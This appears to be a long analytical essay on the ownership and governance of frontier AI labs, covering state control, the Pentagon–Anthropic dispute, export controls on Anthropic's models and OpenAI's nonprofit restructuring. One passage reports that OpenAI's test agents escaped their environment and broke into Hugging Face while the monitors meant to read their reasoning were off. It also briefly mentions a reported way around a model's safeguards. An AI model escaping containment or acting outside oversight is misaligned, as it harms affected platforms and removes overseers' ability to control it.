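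A **publicly funded developer** competes with the existing labs rather than controlling them. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download. The security expert Bruce Schneier, among others, argues for this kind of public AI. It gives users an alternative, but Apertus is far from the frontier, and a public lab would need the same enormous sums as a private one to catch up.

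The last kind is **power from outside**, through licences or orders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. Adam Conner proposes something similar in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Under his proposal, Congress might let the president restrict a model temporarily, but the government would have to disclose the restriction and courts could review it.

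### A government as owner

What AI labs do can seriously harm the public, but the public would probably find it harder than any other group to make decisions as an owner. It is even more divided than the users, because it includes all of them and also people who want the labs shut down.

Citizens would also supervise the lab indirectly, by electing politicians who appoint officials, who appoint the directors who supervise the managers. Members of electricity cooperatives rarely vote, even though electricity is the only issue. A voter choosing a president has to weigh the lab against taxes, wars and food prices. Officials might run the lab badly for years before anyone lost an election over it, and might build its data centres wherever the governing party needed votes.

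Elections bring a different problem, because a new government may want a lab to serve a different purpose. The Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of advanced models, the numbers that make up a trained model. Trump's administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Thirteen months later, the same administration used export controls against a model. A lab signs contracts for chips and power that run for many years, and its managers could not plan far ahead if its purpose might change every four years.

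Secrecy makes supervision even harder, because voters can't judge decisions they never hear about. A listed company has to publish its accounts, but a government can classify what it knows about a model. The Trump administration finished a framework for reviewing frontier models in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers.

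The government would also have conflicting interests as the lab's owner, customer and regulator. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with a large stake would have a reason never to let the companies fail. It would also have a reason to regulate them leniently. In the earlier example of a risky release, a government with 10% of the lab would expect $490 million of the owners' $4.9 billion gain. A finance ministry concerned only with its investment would want the release, while a safety agency that weighed the harm to victims would oppose it. The government's 10% of the votes would not be enough to stop it.

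In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, investor ownership cost 12, or 42 including outsiders' losses of 30. Suppose state ownership would cut outsiders' losses to 5. Investors, employees and users would still lose 9, 4 and 5 from dealing with the lab by contract, so the total would be 23 plus the government's own cost of ownership. That total would be lower than under investor ownership if the government's cost were below 19.

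But the government could also regulate a lab that investors own. If regulation cost 4 and cut outsiders' losses to 12, the total would be 12 + 4 + 12 = 28. State ownership would then have to cost less than 5 to be worthwhile, and employee ownership had a cost of 8 even though employees work at the lab.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

For much of 2026, the US government showed how much control it could have over AI developers without owning them. Its first dispute was over a contract under which Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws a timeline from the appeals court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days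 to accept it, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its removal from department systems within 180 days.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Anthropic (2026) identifies both in its appeals court brief.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
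|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. She thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

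The government told the appeals court that Lin's ruling did not settle the case there, because the two designations were separate actions (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). The majority found the designation reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

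The rulings conflict about the government's motives, but both can be in force because they concern different laws. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

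Katsas's worry is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another lab, but a weaker reason to try to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. Anthropic's controllers kept their right to refuse, but the company says the designation cost it billions in lost business, so other labs could see what a refusal might cost them.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order on early government access to new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how good they are at hacking and other cyber tasks. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose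 those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare.

The order calls this framework voluntary and says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence. Just Security explains that the president could not lawfully have created such a licence without a supporting statute, and the order names none.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

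The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the method revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

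The partner was reportedly Amazon. If so, a shareholder with no votes in Anthropic triggered a decision that Anthropic's founders and trustees could not reverse. Amazon may simply have reported a real danger, as a responsible supplier should, but it also sells rival models through its cloud, so a regulator should check such reports itself.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military and intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. Also, users who send a model questions never receive its weights or code, so it is doubtful that anything has been exported. A customer sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

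Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls. Co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable became available to the public again on July 1.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The government therefore gained a continuing say over future models, roughly what a special share would have given it.

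The shutdown also harmed people outside the dispute. CEPA argues that it hurt defenders who were using the models to find flaws before attackers did. Some European lawmakers took it as proof that Washington could cut off their countries' AI whenever it liked. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging risks and the lack of proportionate remedies.

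### A licence in all but name

Then, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies instead of opening it to everyone as planned. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". The government allowed a broad launch in July.

Conner argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and acted accordingly. That is plausible, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for a month. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve customers one by one. That is the part that the threat of another shutdown may best explain.

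Conner argues more broadly that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together amount to one. Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the voluntary programme as an involuntary system of preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after a model is in use.

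The comparison with a licence is fair in one respect, because a lab now has good reason to get approval before a release. But an ordinary licensing law states the standard applicants must meet and lets them appeal if the agency gets it wrong. As far as the public could see, the labs' arrangement in 2026 had neither feature. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a lab's revenue can demand almost anything in return for approval. It might begin with reasonable safety requirements and later insist on changes to what a model will say about politics.

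### The danger of a government with its own lab

The strongest reason to keep governments off a lab's board is that they already control armies, police and tax collectors. A leader who wants to stay in power illegally needs thousands of these soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. AI agents could take over much of their work. If the government also chose the lab's board, it could remove anyone who insisted that the agents refuse illegal orders.

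In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could object to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance because Hegseth did not appoint its directors. If he had, the public might never have learned that there were grounds for objection.

A private lab could abuse its power too, and nobody elected its founders, but the state can usually arrest founders who break the law. State ownership removes that protection. Officials can also misuse regulation, so the comparison should count only the extra risk of misuse that comes with ownership. If that risk added 10 to outsiders' expected losses in the worked example, the total under state ownership would be at least 33, compared with 28 under regulation. State ownership would then be worse even if the government could run the lab for free.

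Defenders of public control reply that democracies have ways to restrain their governments.

Courts partly restrained this one. Judge Lin temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's designations on March 26, about three weeks after Hegseth made it. But judges often defer to the executive on national security, as the appeals court did. In June the episode was over before any court could rule on it. A company that is losing sales every day will usually settle quickly rather than litigate for a favorable precedent.

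Legislatures can set the rules in advance. They could require the government to publish its reasons for restricting a model, and make the restriction expire unless lawmakers renewed it. Members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. Conner worries that without such rules, an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party's. However, a legislature may do little to restrain a president whose party controls it.

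A **multinational body** would spread control across several governments, so that no single leader could direct the lab. Researchers at the think tank Forethought have suggested modelling it on Intelsat, a satellite organisation that governments founded in 1964. Its members' votes depended on how much they invested. The United States began with about 61%, a share that would leave a country largely unrestrained. A multinational body would also represent some of the foreigners who cannot vote in US elections. But its members would disagree even more than one country's voters do, and the countries with the best labs would have to give up power.

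### One per cent of ByteDance

China's government has used very small stakes to gain board seats at technology companies. In 2021 a firm owned by several state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance, best known for TikTok, also makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots.

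A government with a 1% stake and one of three board seats can't outvote the other two directors. But its director sees the company's plans before the public does and can tell the regulator about them. The other directors also defer to a colleague who they know speaks for a government department. An ordinary investor with 1% wouldn't get a board seat or that deference.

It is hard to tell how much the share adds, because the Chinese government already has stronger powers. The James Madison Institute notes that the government can veto which AI products its citizens may use and what those products may output. ByteDance has said that the stake was a condition of licences for some of its Chinese media services. The case is good evidence that a state can put a director on a company's board for very little money, but it doesn't show that the director decides how ByteDance trains its models.

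### What a government has to own

In 1997, the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked whether governments should run prisons or pay companies to do it. They argued that a private contractor has a strong incentive to cut costs, even in ways that lower quality. A government can leave the job to a contractor if it can write the quality it wants into a contract and check it. Otherwise, if cutting costs would do serious harm, the government may do better to run the service itself.

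Model releases are fairly easy to regulate. A law can forbid a lab to release a model until an inspector has tested it for certain abilities, and everyone can see whether the lab obeyed. The government does not need a seat on the lab's board to regulate releases.

A lab's effort is much harder to check. A law can require a lab to spend a tenth of its computing power on safety research, but managers could relabel ordinary research to meet the target. A public owner could choose managers who cared about the goal. It could also have the lab do work that no company would pay for, such as building a model for a language with few speakers, though a public developer could do that without taking over a private lab.

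| Goal | Cheapest tool likely to work | What ownership would add |
|---|---|---|
| Delay or stop a dangerous release | A licence with published tests and appeals | Little, unless managers can hide what the model does |
| Give the public a share of AI profits | Taxes, or shares without votes | Nothing |
| Keep a lab from moving abroad or selling itself to a hostile buyer | A special share, or foreign-investment law | Little |
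| Secure AI for the armed forces | Contracts with several labs | Control over terms that a private lab might refuse |
| Build useful models that no company would pay for | A public developer | Little, once the public developer exists |
| Make a lab put real effort into safety | No good tool from outside | A lot, if the government itself cares about safety |

The second row covers most of what Sanders, Trump and Altman say they want. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%. It could tax them more heavily, or hold non-voting shares in a lab, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. Neither option would put officials in charge of the lab, although the shares would give the government an interest in a high share price.

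The history of nuclear power suggests that a government may not need to own a dangerous technology for long. In 1946 Congress gave the federal government a monopoly over fissile material and the plants that made it. In 1954 it let private companies build and own reactors under licence, while the government kept the weapons. Inspectors could check a reactor against engineering standards, but nobody yet has standards that good for an AI model. An AI regulator would also need staff who understood the models as well as the labs' own researchers do, and would have to compete with the labs to hire them.

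If the regulator failed, the government could still buy the lab. Switching from public ownership to regulation would be harder, because the officials who had been using the lab would have to agree to give it up.

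## Whether a profit cap and a nonprofit parent survive the need for capital

Frontier AI costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and the people who supply the money may insist on control. This objection applies to every candidate except investors. OpenAI has tested it for longer than any other lab, because a nonprofit has controlled it since 2015. It raised money first through donations, then through stakes with a capped return, and finally through ordinary stock. Investors got OpenAI to drop the cap. The nonprofit kept the power to choose the board but gave up much of its say over how the company is run.

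### From donations to a capped profit

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the nonprofit collected only about $130 million in donations. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Donors get no votes and no return, so their money did not threaten the nonprofit's control, but there was far too little of it. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board that February, told the other founders that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year.

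Three months later OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and everything above it would belong to the nonprofit.

Investors in an ordinary start-up get far more power than OpenAI offered. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms usually ask for board seats and shares with special privileges, and together often hold most of the votes. OpenAI's investors instead agreed in writing that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of the board's members could hold a financial stake at any one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict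 with the mission.

OpenAI's first investors were unusually friendly to it, so their consent is weak evidence of what other investors would accept. They included the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI described its investors as aligned with its mission. The company then had about 100 employees and was not yet trying to build commercial products.

### How the cap worked

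OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

The hundredfold cap did not apply to every investor. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each one and expected the multiples to fall in later rounds. Fortune (2019) reported that investors after the first round would have different caps, and Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was one of these later investors. The best evidence of Microsoft's terms is a target disclosed in court in May 2026. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that in early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion. That is about seven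 times its investment, which is consistent with OpenAI's forecast of lower multiples, but the target may not have been the cap.

A profit cap can make investors more careful. In the earlier example of a risky release, an investor who had reached the cap would gain nothing if the release went well, and could lose whatever the company had not yet paid them if it caused an accident. But an investor who had made only three times their money under a hundredfold cap would be as eager for the company to grow as any ordinary shareholder.

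OpenAI grew so fast that its first investors may have come close to their profit cap. If one of them bought in when the company was worth $3 billion, and new share issues later halved that investor's percentage, the stake would be worth 100 times its cost once OpenAI reached $600 billion. The Next Web reported a valuation of $852 billion in 2026.

OpenAI may have agreed to loosen the caps long before it abolished them. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 200 times after four increases and 600 times after ten. An investor whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would fall further below the cap every year, and few investments grow that fast for long. If the reports were right, the cap would eventually have affected only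 investors with exceptional returns.

### What later investors demanded

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, OpenAI needed far more money than its early supporters could give, and new investors set conditions. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure and lift its profit cap within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI said in December 2024 that investors wanted to back it but needed conventional equity at this scale.

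OpenAI's first plan would have given investors more than that. In December 2024, the company proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit funded charitable work in health care, education and science. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the coalition of critics Not For Private Gain, points out that this would have left the nonprofit with no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

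When OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, it still planned to remove the profit cap. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. He thought it no longer made sense now that there were many strong competitors.

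| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power | Managed the company through its board | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Always | Not required | On safety and security only |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's claim on the company | About 2% of the equity, plus everything above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus rights to more shares |

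SoftBank completed its investment in December 2025 even though a nonprofit still appointed every director. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that people who supply capital on this scale must control the firm. The investors wanted the chance of an unlimited return, and once they had it, they accepted having almost no say over the board.

This episode is much weaker evidence that a nonprofit can stand up to investors by itself. The nonprofit's own board had been ready to give up control a year earlier. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could obstruct the deal, so investors who wanted the cap removed by the end of 2025 needed a plan those officials would accept. A lab without such officials behind its trustees might well have ended up with the December 2024 plan.

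### What the nonprofit gave up

The 26% stake is worth more than the old arrangement if OpenAI does fairly well, and less if it does extraordinarily well. Let V be everything the company eventually pays out, and L the most that investors and employees could have received under their caps. Under the caps the nonprofit would get V − L, or nothing if V were smaller than L. With 26% of the equity it gets 0.26V. The cap pays more when

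V − L > 0.26V, which means V > L / 0.74 ≈ 1.35L

Suppose the caps added up to $500 billion. That figure is invented, since OpenAI has not published the caps.

| Total paid out, $ billion | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 78 |
| 500 | 0 | 130 |
| 676 | 176 | 176 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 260 |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 1,300 |

OpenAI designed the cap for the outcome in the bottom row. In 2019 it expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. Under the cap, if OpenAI earned a large part of the world's income, its nonprofit parent would have received almost all of it. Under the new arrangement, most of that income would go to stockholders.

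The comparison leaves out the nonprofit's old 2% stake, which would have added a little to what it received under the caps. It also leaves out dilution, which will shrink the nonprofit's 26% stake whenever OpenAI issues new shares to others. And it treats L as fixed, but if the caps really were rising by 20% a year, L would have kept growing, which makes the equity look better.

The largest omission is a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That requires average growth of nearly 17% a year. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, which valued the whole company at about $500 billion. A tenfold rise would take that to $5 trillion, even without new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would get. To match the caps in the bottom row, the Foundation would need 90% of the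 company, which no plausible warrant would provide. But if the caps had added up to $4 trillion, the nonprofit would have been left with only $1 trillion, less than the 26% stake alone would be worth. Without knowing the caps, outsiders cannot tell whether the public lost by the exchange.

One clear advantage of the equity is that the Foundation can sell some of it and spend the money before anyone builds AGI. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, $167 billion in all, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, roughly 0.02% of the total. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, still less than 1%.

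Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could make the Foundation favour speed over caution, because the warrant pays out only if the share price reaches a certain level before a deadline.

### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation's power over the board comes from a separate class of stock, Class N (unrelated to Anthropic's Class N shares), rather than from its 26% stake. Only the Foundation holds this stock, which lets it appoint every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and replace them at any time. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole equity stake and still choose the board.

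But selling shares would make the Foundation's choices of directors easier to undo. Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the other stockholders need about 90% of their 74% to reach two thirds. If its stake fell to 5%, they would need only about 70% of their votes. Investors could then more easily remove a director they thought too cautious, but the Foundation would still name the replacement.

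Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* describes the people who guard OpenAI's mission as fully insulated from investors. That is true of their seats at the Foundation, but most of them also sit on the company's board, from which investors can remove them.

The Foundation's other important power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives its papers.

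This power is hard to assess because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a matter of safety and security. Releasing a model clearly qualifies, but campaigning against a safety law might not. In that case, the directors could weigh stockholders' returns as they would at any other public benefit corporation.

### The attorneys general's conditions

Delaware's attorney general was involved because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. California's, Rob Bonta, said that his office had investigated the plans for a year and a half (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI had accepted about 20 conditions. Some of them protect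 the Foundation's control directly:

- The company may not create new stock that votes on directors without the Foundation's approval, except in connection with an acquisition and in a few similar cases.
- The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides.
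- Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to sit only on the Foundation's board.

OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission and meet regularly with Bonta's office. It also had to adopt its old charter as the company's principles. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

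The conditions don't prevent the Foundation from giving up control voluntarily. Under the memorandum with California Attorney General Bonta, the Foundation's board may relinquish its Class N stock. Bonta would get 21 days' notice and could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the plan, but the notice doesn't give him a veto, so he would probably have to go to court to stop it.

### Musk's lawsuit

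Musk himself sued to enforce OpenAI's original mission, accusing Altman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He also sued Microsoft, claiming that its $10 billion investment in 2023 had led OpenAI to abandon the cap, according to the Daily Journal. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely, Fortune (2026) reports.

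The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out that nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and adds that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. In a social media post quoted by PBS, Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal.

The deadline for suing matters particularly when an organisation changes gradually. OpenAI changed in steps between 2019 and 2025, and each looked modest beside the one before. A donor who sued in 2019 would have struggled to show harm, but one who waited to see where the steps led risked being too late. Musk was also an awkward defender of the public interest because he owned a rival lab. The attorneys general have no competing product, and since October 2025 they have had written commitments to enforce.

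### The Foundation's first year

The trial revealed more about how the Foundation uses its powers than OpenAI had disclosed. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before finishing a review, and that nobody had objected. This is the best evidence so far that the committee has an effect. But no one has said which models it delayed, for how long or what the delays cost, so they may have been easy to accept.

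A harder test came on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructed the attack from technical reports. Around 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI needed a week to realise that they were its own. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in late June but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors meant to read the agents' reasoning had not been running.

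The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because these models were still in testing. Its wider right to approve safety decisions might have helped, but only if someone had told it about the earlier warnings. Outsiders do not know whether anyone did. Kolter's colleagues on the committee are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had any staff of their own, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants.

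OpenAI answered some of this by saying that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, announcing new safeguards and slowing its training of models. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claims that the restructuring kept the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a less flattering impression at the trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he said that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body whose committee can stop a release, though he may have meant only that the nonprofit doesn't do research, which its critics accept.

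The critics found no proven breach of the conditions, but they judged OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three of them: putting the mission first on safety, giving the Foundation enough resources and having a majority of independent directors. The last depends heavily on who counts as independent, which the company's board decides. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but the two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

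The *OpenAI Report Card* lists more than $2 billion of personal stakes that Altman holds in roughly nine companies doing business with OpenAI. It also points to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. This doesn't show that either man put his own interests first, but it does mean that the board has to police conflicts of interest among its own members.

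The overlap between the boards makes that harder. The Foundation's main power is to dismiss the company's directors, but nine of the Foundation's own eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and the other two could not outvote them. The nine must also switch between two sets of duties, sometimes on the same afternoon. The conditions require them to attend yearly training on this from the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

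Kolter was the only one outside the company's board until September 9, 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. The critics called the appointment a public relations move because it came during an uproar over safety and about six weeks before the deadline. Whatever the motive, the committee gained a second member who understands the technology and has no duty to the company's stockholders, which probably matters more than one extra vote on a board of eleven.

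### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

DeepMind's founders tried to get something like the OpenAI Foundation's position after they had sold their London start-up to Google in 2014. They negotiated for years for more independence, partly because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. One idea was to adopt a legal structure that nonprofits use. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team.

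DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Google owned the company and paid for its research, writing off a loan of about £1.1 billion in 2019 alone. The founders could have threatened to resign, but resigning would have meant leaving behind the computers and everything DeepMind had built. At OpenAI, the nonprofit had control before the first investor arrived, so investors had to persuade it to give something up. Because the nonprofit was a charity, it also had legal protection from California and Delaware, which DeepMind's mission lacked because Google had bought an ordinary company.

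Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that their different structures matter little. All three need enormous sums, and she argues that they resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. Her argument is about how labs behave, and a nonprofit that appoints every director could still let the company behave like any other. But OpenAI and DeepMind ended up with very different arrangements for who keeps formal power, which is a narrower question. With only two cases, it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the order of events and how much from the attorneys general.

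### What a stock market listing would test

OpenAI is preparing to go public at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. Aguilar and Bracy say the Foundation would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. The listing documents will show whether the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract remain in place. The Foundation would have to approve any new stock that let investors vote on directors. If it gave up some of its control to make the listing easier, that would be strong evidence that a nonprofit parent can't survive the need for capital.

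A successful listing with the Foundation's powers unchanged would be weaker evidence in the other direction. Investors accepted the Foundation in 2025, when they were competing to get into AI companies, and a nonprofit can set terms more easily when people are eager to give it money. Setting terms is harder when a lab needs cash and investors are nervous. OpenAI may be close to that position. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, no higher than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes. If a large investor offered to cover a shortfall in exchange for board seats, the Foundation's directors would have to choose between keeping control and funding the company's next training run.

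A costly decision by the safety committee would be just as informative. Suppose the committee held back a finished model for six months while a rival released a similar one and OpenAI's share price fell. If the company obeyed and the Foundation kept the committee's members, outsiders would have good reason to believe that the nonprofit really controls the company.

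## What happens when mission guardians defy investors and staff

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. Investors and staff refused to accept the decision, and five days later he was chief executive again and most of the directors were leaving. The directors were mission guardians, people whom investors do not choose and who may put a firm's mission before investors' returns. No court had overruled them, and investors could not vote them out.

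### Five days in November

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. Microsoft owned 49% of the operating company but had no say in who ran it.

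Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he compiled 52 pages of evidence against Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). On November 16, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

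They told Altman by video call at noon the next day, a Friday. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest.

Over the weekend, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board. Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors they could not have a duty to let the company die, and that one of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". After the dismissal, the remaining directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

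On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff.

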